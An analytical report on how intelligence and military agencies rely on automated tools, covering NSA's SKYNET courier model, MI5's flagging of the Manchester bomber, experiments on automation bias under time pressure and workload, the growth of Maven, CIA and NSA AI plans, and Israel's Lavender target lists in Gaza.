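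Critics focused on the training data. Popular Science's *Can the NSA's Machines Recognize a Terrorist*, drawing on an investigation by the technology site Ars Technica, pointed out that such methods are reliable only when trained on a large number of correct examples. Seven examples are also too few for a good test. At a threshold that missed half of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. The lowest false-alarm rate is also based on few cases, since 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones.

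The developers kept only the extra training phones that had "interesting" travel patterns, so the model was partly learning what NSA already considered suspicious. It also got worse on one measure, for which the developers turned each held-out courier's rank into a fraction (one half for second place, one fifth for fifth) and averaged the fractions. The average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 after they added the phones. Even an average of 1/10 could mean that one courier came second, another came fifth and the other five ranked far lower.

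The developers' best evidence was that NSA was already targeting 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The model had clearly found something that NSA's analysts also looked for, but the targets were not necessarily couriers. It is also unclear whether the developers excluded the phones they had used to train the model from this count.

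One slide shows how such a model can go wrong. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, whom Privacy SOS identifies as Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide doesn't support later accounts that made him the top result overall. It lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as having worked for Al Jazeera. He has denied belonging to al-Qaeda. The slide includes a reference number from the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so the membership label may well have come from there and not from the model. A reporter who covers militants can travel much as a courier does, and the model's features measured travel and phone use but not the reasons for them.

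Public documents reveal very little about what NSA did with the scores. The slides describe the findings as preliminary and mention many phones with interesting travel patterns that NSA was not yet targeting, but they don't record what happened to those phones afterwards. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises commentary that connected the programme with a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". The slides justify serious doubts about the statistics, but they mention no strikes and are not evidence for a number of deaths. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, NSA did not answer when asked whether it still used the programme or a version of it. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker, brought a related lawsuit, and his lawyer said that the United States had been trying to kill him. A court dismissed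 the case after the government argued that it would expose state secrets.

### The Manchester data exercise

An attack can still happen after software has put the right person on a list, as MI5 found in 2017. On 22 May, Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. MI5 had investigated him briefly in 2014 and then closed his file. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017), an independent assessment of the internal reviews by MI5 and the police, reported that MI5 had about 3,000 active subjects of interest at the time and more than 20,000 closed ones. Nobody was actively monitoring the closed records, so new intelligence about a closed subject could go unread, although MI5 had introduced rules since 2015 to reduce that risk.

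MI5 also ran an automated exercise to find closed subjects who might have become dangerous again. Saunders gives the most detailed public account of it and names two linked processes, CLEMATIS and DAFFODIL. CLEMATIS flagged Abedi because his circumstances met one of its predetermined triggers, and MI5 noted this on 3 March 2017. A team examined each flagged person and made further checks to decide whether to refer Abedi to DAFFODIL. Staff scheduled a meeting on the referral for 31 May. The attack came nine days before the meeting and 80 days after MI5 noted the flag.

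Anderson wrote that the process picked out Abedi as one of "a small number of individuals", but Saunders wrote that CLEMATIS flagged him along with "a significant number" of other closed subjects. Both could be right if many people met a trigger and only a few remained after the team's checks, though neither published a figure.

In either case, the software had reduced more than 20,000 files to a list with Abedi's name on it. People had to do the remaining work, and after eleven weeks they had not finished. The bottleneck had moved from finding the file to reviewing it. The Cipher Brief describes a similar pattern in American agencies, where an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for coordination, validation or approval.

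An earlier meeting would probably not have stopped the attack. An MI5 witness told the inquiry that it was by no means certain that Abedi would have gone forward, and that DAFFODIL would have had no new information about him, only a "fresh pair of eyes". Saunders concluded that this "was not a missed opportunity", though he thought the correct flag was a good reason to invest more in this kind of analysis.

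He found a more serious failure in how officers handled intelligence they had read. MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the attack. Anderson reported that MI5 had taken them to concern either innocent activity or ordinary crime, but Saunders heard from the officers themselves and found that they had considered a possible link to terrorism. One officer should have reported the second piece sooner, and because of the delay, MI5 missed a chance to take a step that might have uncovered the plot. MI5's internal review also found that it had missed an opportunity to place Abedi on a port watch after he travelled to Libya in April. A watch would have triggered an alert when he returned.

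Neither published account explains why the meeting was set for 31 May, so it is unclear whether a staff shortage accounts for the eleven weeks. An officer in MI5's north-west team said the team was "struggling to cope" in 2017 and had difficulty finding time for intelligence about closed subjects. But another MI5 witness denied that pressure on resources had affected any decision about Abedi, and Saunders accepted this.

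The internal reviews recommended improving the automated tool, partly by giving it more data. They also proposed sharing more of what MI5 knew with neighbourhood police and other agencies, so that more people could help manage the risk from closed subjects. Saunders reported that there were more than 40,000 closed subjects by November 2021, about twice the 2017 figure, while around 3,000 people were still under active investigation. If people on the larger list met the triggers at the same rate, MI5 would have had about twice as many flags to review, unless it made the triggers stricter.

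## Reliance and workload: how pressure changes the use of a tool's advice

Reviewers who get more flags than they can examine properly must either let some wait or spend less time on each. Those who spend less time will probably rely more on the label or score that came with the flag. Psychologists have studied since at least the early 1990s how much more people rely on a tool's advice under pressure, and whether doing so is a mistake. Most of their experiments used simulated cockpits, medical images or airport luggage, and hardly any involved working intelligence analysts.

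### Bias, complacency and aversion

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability warrants. An analyst who accepts every label from a vehicle detector is probably biased if the detector is right 70% of the time, but may not be if it is right 99.9% of the time.

The bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output. For example, an analyst reports a missile launcher because the detector labelled a crane lorry as one. Horowitz and Kahn describe a military case from 2003, when two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to the deaths, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

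An analyst makes an omission error when they miss something because the tool did not flag it. If the detector draws no box around a launcher under camouflage netting, the analyst may go on to the next image without searching this one.

Neither kind of error proves that the person was biased, since anyone who relies on an imperfect tool will sometimes be wrong along with it. It helps to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reported such a comparison for a simulated air traffic control task, in which participants had to spot aircraft on conflicting paths. Participants with the aid were more accurate than those without it when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. Some of those errors must therefore have come from the advice.

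Complacency means monitoring a tool less closely than its record of errors warrants. An analyst might compare ten machine translations a week with the original recordings while the program is new, then stop after finding no mistakes in three months. The program may still be working well, but she would no longer notice if it got worse. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

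People can also rely on a tool too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm does better. An imagery analyst who once saw the detector label a school bus as a launcher might go back to searching by hand, even though the detector finds more launchers than she does in tests. She would then miss some that it would have found.

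### When skipping a check makes sense

It is hard to tell whether a busy analyst is biased, because a heavy workload can be a good reason to check less. Checking one of a tool's outputs is worth the time when

(1 − r) · d · L > v

where r is the tool's reliability, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and v is the value of the next item, which the analyst gives up by spending the time on a check. L and v have to be in the same units.

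Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, checking catches 60% of its errors, and each error that gets through causes a loss of 100. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 on average. On a quiet day, when the next item in the queue is worth 1, the analyst should check. During a crisis, when the next item is worth 5, she should skip the check and open that item, even though the tool is no more reliable than before and her opinion of it need not change.

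More errors get through when the analyst stops checking the tool's outputs. Of every 100 outputs, 5 are wrong. She would catch 3 of these by checking, so without checks 5 errors get through instead of 2. An inspector who counted only the errors might conclude that she had become careless, even though she had made the best use of her time.

The rule can also be rearranged to show how reliable a tool must be before checking it stops being worthwhile:

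r > 1 − v / (d · L)

With these numbers, the analyst should stop checking the tool once its reliability exceeds about 98% if v is 1, or about 92% if v is 5. A tool that is 95% reliable is therefore worth checking when v is 1 but not when v is 5, so the decision depends on the length and urgency of the queue.

A tool's alerts and its silence can differ greatly in reliability. The message filter in the opening example flagged 1,089 messages, of which only about 8% were relevant. For those alerts, r is 0.08, and a check is worth about 55 if the other numbers stay the same, so checking every alert is clearly worthwhile, even when analysts are busy. Among the 98,911 messages that the filter did not flag, just 10 were relevant. Checking one of these is worth about 0.006, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from missing a relevant message is at least 16,500 times the value of the next item. A missed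 attack might well do that much harm, but most missed messages would not. An analyst who opens every alert and never looks at an unflagged message may therefore be acting sensibly, but will still make omission errors.

The calculation leaves out one benefit of checking: the analyst learns what r is. If she skips every check for a month, her 95% estimate is a month old. An occasional check is therefore worthwhile even when the rule, applied to a single item, doesn't justify it.

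Showing bias requires more evidence than a drop in checking when workload rises. One sign would be an analyst who skips checks even when nothing else is waiting, since checking then takes little time from other work. Another would be an analyst who has seen the records of two tools, one right 70% of the time and the other 95%, and checks both equally rarely. A third would be people repeatedly giving up correct answers to agree with a tool they knew was less accurate than they were. Few experiments assign values to both errors and time, so clean tests of bias are rare.

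### When the tool is one job among several

The classic experiment on complacency varied how much people had to do besides monitoring automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

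For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the others. But when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant.

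The checking rule explains part of this. Steering and fuel management gave participants something else to do with each second, which raised v from almost nothing. The difference between constant and changing reliability is harder to explain. Some routines in the constant condition were poor the whole time, and a person who adjusted checking to reliability should have watched those closely. Participants seem instead to have stopped paying attention to something that never appeared to change. This would be true complacency, although the rule cannot be applied exactly because participants had no stated penalty for missing a failure.

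The result suggests that an analyst would probably look vigilant in an agency trial where her only task was to watch a detector for mistakes. She might miss many of those mistakes on an ordinary shift, with three reports due and a colleague on the phone. The experiment is still a distant comparison, since it used a 1993 flight simulator and half-hour sessions.

Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias occurs in both groups, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams is relevant to agencies where several colleagues check each report, because a mistake in a machine translation could mislead all of them if they start from the same one.

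### When the clock is running

Experiments with a time limit have given mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues' *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence that people depend more on automation when time is short, and work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that they rely on it less. If a tool is more accurate than a person in a hurry, that person will do better by following it more often.

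Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, asked people to screen X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per bag. Some worked without an aid, some had a highly reliable one, and others had one of low reliability. In one experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the bag, and the shorter time made people less accurate with or without an aid. In the other, they inspected the bag before seeing the advice, and the shorter time hurt only the people working without an aid.

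The highly reliable aid's advice protected rushed participants only when they had looked at the bag for themselves beforehand. If they had handed the decision to the aid, its advice should have protected them in both experiments. In most cases, participants were also less accurate than they would have been if they had followed the highly reliable aid every time, so their main problem was relying on it too little or on the wrong occasions. However, accuracy does not show how much of a bag someone examined. A related experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured both accuracy and how people searched the image.

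### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments and the one closest to a national security task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In each round they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was described as either having gone through extensive testing and training or still being in the middle of it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

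Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after a recommendation. In the harder rounds, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change after advice from the algorithm and about 4.1 points more likely after advice from the human analyst. The difficulty seems to have made them more open to advice in general. Accepting advice more readily under pressure may be a mistake, but it isn't specific to automation.

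The effect of the shorter time limit cannot be isolated either, because the harder rounds, which allowed 7 seconds instead of 10, also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier rounds. Someone who can see less of an aircraft has good reason to give more weight to another opinion.

Participants with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight aversion among people who know nothing about AI, followed by overconfidence among those who know a little. Participants who did well in the practice rounds were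 also less likely to change their answers. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

These rates measure how often people followed advice, which is not quite the same as bias. If the different kinds of recommendation were equally common, half of them were wrong, but participants did not know that. They had been told that some advisers were extensively tested, and could reasonably have believed it.

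Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable for this task because the researchers see no reason why people who identify aircraft for a living would behave differently. There is some reason to doubt that, since participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice and would have averaged 2.5 by guessing between the two possible answers. A trained imagery analyst would have much better grounds for sticking to her own answer.

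### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to do a task from their regular work: estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had ten seconds, shown by a countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

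The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. A "negative consultation" occurred when an expert's initial estimate was correct but their final one was incorrect after they saw an incorrect estimate from the AI.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
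| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The weights come from a statistical model of how the experts' final answers depended on the two estimates. Under the countdown, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight and their own less. But they made negative consultations equally often in both conditions, in about 7% of all judgements.

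Much of the increase in the weight experts gave the AI may have been sensible. A person who combines two independent estimates should weight each one by the inverse of its squared error. The countdown raised the experts' own average error from 13.6 to 15.3, which raised their squared error by about 27%. If they began by giving the AI about 42% of the total weight, they should then have given it about 48%, and they gave it about 49%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the experts' errors were unrelated to the AI's and that average error is a fair guide to squared error. It also does not show that 42% was the right starting share. But it suggests that an expert could rely more on the AI under pressure without becoming more biased.

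The accuracy results were consistent with this pattern. The experts were more accurate on average with the AI under time pressure than alone with no time limit. Time pressure lowered their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when they worked alone and by only 0.5 with the AI, though the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

The AI improved experts' estimates on average, but switching to its side of the 25% threshold did slightly more harm than good. Experts made this switch 67 times, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. An agency could have the same problem with a tool that improves analysts' estimates overall but misleads them near the threshold for action.

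Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are known to be inconsistent, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may change a right answer to a wrong one without any advice. The study had no group that repeated the task alone, so it cannot show how many of the changes the AI caused. But the 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

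Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, since the average error in negative consultations rose from 19.4 to 27.8. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the results conflict

A countdown and a backlog put people under pressure in different ways. With a countdown, everyone gets the same few seconds for each item and can't save time on one bag or tissue image to spend on another. This mainly makes people less accurate and their checks less likely to catch an error, which lowers d. An analyst with a backlog can take as long as she likes over one message, but the rest of the queue waits, which raises v. Rosbach and colleagues similarly note, in discussing their own study, that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases. The 1993 simulator, in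 which people had to divide their attention among several jobs, resembles an analyst's day more closely than the later experiments do.

When people see the advice also matters. Rieger and Manzey's participants performed better under pressure when they had inspected the bag before seeing the advice. Similarly, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that people in other studies relied more on a recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The experts in the pathology study had judged each image alone, but two weeks earlier, and many had probably forgotten their answers. Intelligence analysts usually see the tool's output before they form a judgment. The yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst opens it, and she reads the translation before the original, which she may not read at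 all.

Another difference is how hard the output is to check. A pathologist can check the AI's estimate by looking at the image in front of her. An analyst who does not speak Pashto is unlikely to find a mistake in a translated message, however long she looks at the original. For her d is close to zero, so she relies on the translation completely whether she is busy or not. A summary of forty reports falls in between. She could check it properly by reading the reports, but the summary was meant to save her from doing that. An experiment in which checking takes two seconds may therefore be weak evidence about tools whose output takes an hour to check.

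Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose. Some of this caution, which researchers often call aversion, may be justified, because checking is more worthwhile when more is at stake. Higher stakes could push an analyst to check a tool's advice while a heavier workload pushes the same analyst to accept it. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one of them will do.

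### Experts and working analysts

Experts doing realistic work seem to show weaker automation bias than the public. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of people using AI to analyse data. They found that the studies reporting clear bias had mostly recruited online crowd workers, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Other studies had tested experts on tasks they might do in their jobs and found much weaker bias or none.

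Ziadeh and Knoche think that motivation explains much of the difference. Crowd workers want to finish quickly and move on to the next paid task, and they lose nothing when the AI is wrong about a prisoner they will never meet. In the checking rule, their L is close to zero and their v is the next payment, so they have little reason to check. An experiment on crowd workers can therefore show strong automation bias even though the workers have made a reasonable choice about their time.

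This is only partly good news for agencies, because the studies being compared differed in their tools and tasks as well as in expertise. A weaker effect among experts is also compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are affected too. In the pathology study, longer experience went with less movement towards the AI's figure, but even that very experienced group had 38 negative consultations. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimate also tended to move less towards the AI's, but greater confidence in an AI-assisted answer tended to go with more movement.

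Imagery analysts may have less protection than other experts. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching through text, images or video is tiring, and that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. They also found that some overloaded users accept whatever the system recommends, while others stop using it because it has made their work more complicated. In an office with both kinds of people, average reliance might hardly change under pressure, even though those who accepted the tool's advice would miss whatever it overlooked and those who had stopped using it would miss things it had found.

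None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts. The Ariane study did, but its participants had only a keyword search, so it cannot show how analysts respond when a program offers an answer. Public experiments on working analysts and AI tools are extremely scarce, and none appears to have varied the analysts' workload and measured how much they then relied on a tool, whether an older detector or a recent language model.

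Researchers could fairly easily design an experiment to test whether analysts check machine-written summaries less often when they have more work. They could give analysts a queue of realistic reports with summaries, some containing deliberate errors, and let them decide how long to spend on each. They would vary how fast new reports arrived and record how often the analysts opened the originals. To distinguish bias from a sensible decision to save time, they would also have to tell the analysts how often the summaries were wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Agencies may have run such tests in secret, but without published results, outsiders have to estimate how analysts behave from studies of pathologists, luggage screeners and members of the public, none of whom had thousands of other items waiting.

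## How agencies come to depend on a tool

Experiments on reliance measure what individuals do with a tool's advice, but an agency can also depend on a tool as an institution, when its staffing, pace and procedures are based on having it. This can happen even if every analyst there is sceptical of the tool.

Suppose that an office receives 2,000 items an hour and has 40 analysts. Each analyst needs a minute per item, so together they can handle 2,400 an hour. The agency buys a tool that cuts the time per item to 15 seconds, including a full check of the tool's output. It then moves half the analysts to other work, and later doubles collection because the office can handle the extra items. After a few years, the remaining analysts are so out of practice that they would need 80 seconds per item without the tool.

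| | Items per hour | Analysts | Share examined with the tool | Share they could examine without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arrives | 2,000 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Half the analysts move | 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 60% |
| Collection doubles | 4,000 | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| Analysts lose practice | 4,000 | 20 | 100% | 22.5% |

The analysts always check everything the tool produces, so none of them relies on it, and they may all think poorly of it. At first the office would have lost nothing if the tool had failed, but by the end it would lose more than three-quarters of its work. An official who looked only at the office's output would not notice this dependence, because the analysts get through everything as long as the tool works.

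Analysts can also rely on a tool that their agency does not depend on. For example, a linguist might pass on machine translations without reading them, in an office that still has enough linguists to translate everything by hand. She relies on the program completely, but the agency could remove it right away with little disruption.

### How dependence builds up

An agency can lose posts without dismissing anybody, by leaving vacancies unfilled or moving analysts to a subject that has no tool yet. It may have bought the tool so that it could move them. Refilling the posts is slow if the analysts have left or changed specialism. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training an expert takes about seven years.

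The expected pace rises because the people who receive the work get used to faster answers. A commander who gets an answer in ten minutes will plan on ten minutes next time, and other offices will arrange their work around his. One answer a day then counts as a failure, although it was acceptable before the tool.

A tool that can process more data removes one reason to limit collection, so collection grows. An agency that can examine only 2,000 images an hour has little use for 4,000, but a tool that handles 4,000 makes the extra images worth buying. Meanwhile, analysts who seldom examine images without the tool get worse at it, and new recruits may never learn how.

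Data formats and contracts tie the agency to one supplier. Staff save their labels, notes and links in the tool's format, write procedures based on its screens and build small applications on top of it. A competitor would have to convert or replace all of this, so switching costs more with every year of use.

### Maven's growth

Maven is the best public test of these mechanisms because officials, contractors and researchers have all described it. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes two products with that name: NGA Maven, a tool for analysing imagery, and Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform combines satellite intelligence, reports on friendly units, social media posts and other data in one interface.

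Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, in Defense Daily, gives about the same figure for Maven Smart System, so it is unclear which product's users he was counting. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 users in 2026 is an inference from the 20,000 and Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. User counts also don't measure dependence, since someone who opens the platform once a month may hardly need it.

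NATO has also adopted a version of the platform, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The American colonel who runs the project said that more than 50 applications were added to it during 2025. He also said that NATO keeps its data on its own servers and that the platform complies with NATO's technical standards. Those precautions should make it easier to move the data to another supplier, but the applications would still have to be rebuilt.

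The evidence is strongest for a rise in pace. Whitworth said that in an exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between detecting and engaging a target from hours to minutes. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a fall from days to minutes at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Neither source explains how the times were measured. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps' commander judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, and army leaders now hope that units will make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision if each decision took up only one person's time.

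CSIS writes that the platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before, but it gives no source for the earlier figure. If planners now expect that rate, they are assuming the platform will work.

Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which the corps revised its procedures along with the software, while Palantir engineers accompanied it on deployments abroad. A Pentagon official said in March 2026 that staff used to do the same work in eight or nine separate systems. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it still runs those systems.

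There is less evidence that Maven has increased collection. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the number has since grown significantly, but many of these may be old sources newly connected to it. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that NGA uses AI to sift through "the millions of detectors we get a day", presumably meaning detections. Detections are themselves the output of software, and an agency that generates millions of them needs another tool to read them. A former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA has described language models that look for patterns across thousands of detections.

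The supplier's position has strengthened in some parts of the system, but not all. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies had taken part, and some interviewees thought as many as 70 had. The main contractor brought companies in and dropped them, and at times several competed to supply the object detectors. Palantir, the main supplier of the interface and workflow software, began as a subcontractor and became a joint lead contractor. The army could therefore replace a detector fairly easily, but the screens and procedures around it were harder to change.

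According to MeriTalk, the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the platform rose by $795 million in 2025, to $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the platform become a programme of record, which gives it a more permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. Because the platform's language models had all come from one company, Anthropic, the Pentagon's dispute with that company in 2026 caused problems.

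There is no public evidence on whether analysts have lost skills because of Maven, and no published count of the posts it has replaced, although one comparison of staff numbers has become famous.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had shown it could match the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and Probasco added that many people regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

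The study does not define performance, which might mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else, and it gives no figures for either cell. It also does not cite a source for the 2,000 or explain who they were. It covers how the army and its contractors developed the platform, and Probasco deliberately left out the details of how the platform works. The research consisted mainly of interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one exercise. The corps was also a partner that gave the project data and access, and it may well have supplied the comparison itself.

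The two cells are hard to compare because they differed in several ways. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the cell of 20 worked in exercises that ended with units firing at practice targets. The 2,000 people in the 2003 cell may have included some who ran sensors or prepared imagery, work that NGA, satellite companies and contractors' engineers now do outside the cell of 20. Computers and communications also improved a great deal in 20 years, independently of Maven. A fairer test would give the same targets to two present-day cells, one with the platform and one without, and measure both their speed and their mistakes.

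The claim has grown as people have repeated it. Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had been able to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, and credited NGA Maven along with Maven Smart System, but he added no measurement. CSIS also adds none, though it calls the original passage the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity.

The corps did not shrink a cell from 2,000 people to 20. If it had, the cell would be extremely dependent on the platform, because 20 people working at the 2003 rate without the platform would do about 1% of the work. The comparison suggests how many posts an army might think it could do without, but no public source shows that it has cut them.

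Probasco's study is better evidence that soldiers can be sceptical of a tool while their unit depends on it. Some doubted at first that AI would help artillery, and operators later switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. Yet without the platform, the army staff who coordinate artillery would lose easy access to satellite data and have to go back to requesting and approving strikes by hand.

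### Plans at the CIA and NSA

Less is public about how far the CIA and NSA have gone in adopting AI, and most of it comes from announcements by their leaders. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no human was involved. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous".

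Defense One's wording is weaker and safer, because software can generate a report that an analyst has commissioned and later corrects. None of the three articles identifies the report's subject or readers, or states whether anyone checked it before release. In any case, one report would not make the CIA dependent on the software, since the agency could stop producing such reports.

The AI "co-workers" that Ellis announced could have a larger effect, because the CIA intends to build them into its analysts' platforms. Semafor reports that he expects this within two years. The tools would draft key judgements, edit text, check drafts against the agency's standards for analysis and pick out trends for people to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

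Ellis said that the co-workers would not do the analysts' thinking. But drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from thinking, because the writer has to decide what the evidence supports and with how much confidence. An analyst who edits a machine's draft may get less practice at making those decisions. If the same model writes a draft and compares it with the standards, the comparison is not an independent check.

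ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) relays a Nextgov/FCW report, based on an unnamed source, that the NSA will set up new mission centres, including one for AI, starting in October 2026. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, has promised that people will always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was speaking about compliance with the law, which does not guarantee that an output is accurate.

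Such checks would also use up much of the time the software saves, and an agency that had already reassigned its analysts would find the promise very hard to keep.

Both agencies want several suppliers. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and in June 2026 the White House directed agencies to avoid relying too much on any one firm. Having several suppliers makes an agency less dependent on each company, but it may still depend just as heavily on having some model to do the work.

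### Israeli target lists in Gaza

The most detailed account of intelligence officers working at a pace only software could sustain is from the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli news outlets +972 and Local Call. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people with high scores became potential targets for air strikes.

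In earlier wars, according to these officers, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. Staff checked the evidence against each person, which they could do for a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, far more than staff could investigate by hand, so the policy depended on software from the start. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

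About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked several hundred of the program's choices and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then stopped requiring officers to look at the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. He also described constant pressure for more targets, and said the army lowered the score needed for a strike on days when it ran short of targets.

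Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours. If one in ten was wrong, 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. This is a rough estimate, because 37,000 was the peak number of people marked, not the number attacked, and the error rate probably rose whenever the army lowered the threshold. Checking each person's sex would also have missed the mistake that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

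All of these details about Lavender's use in the war come from unnamed officers, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone. Their accounts broadly agree, but no published records confirm them. Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian in a statement that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

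The statement conflicts directly with the officers' account, because the officers said that the army had dropped the requirement for a proper examination in the case of junior militants. A 20-second review would not by itself contradict the statement, since an officer under pressure can rush an examination that a directive requires. The statement gives no review times or error rates that could settle the matter.

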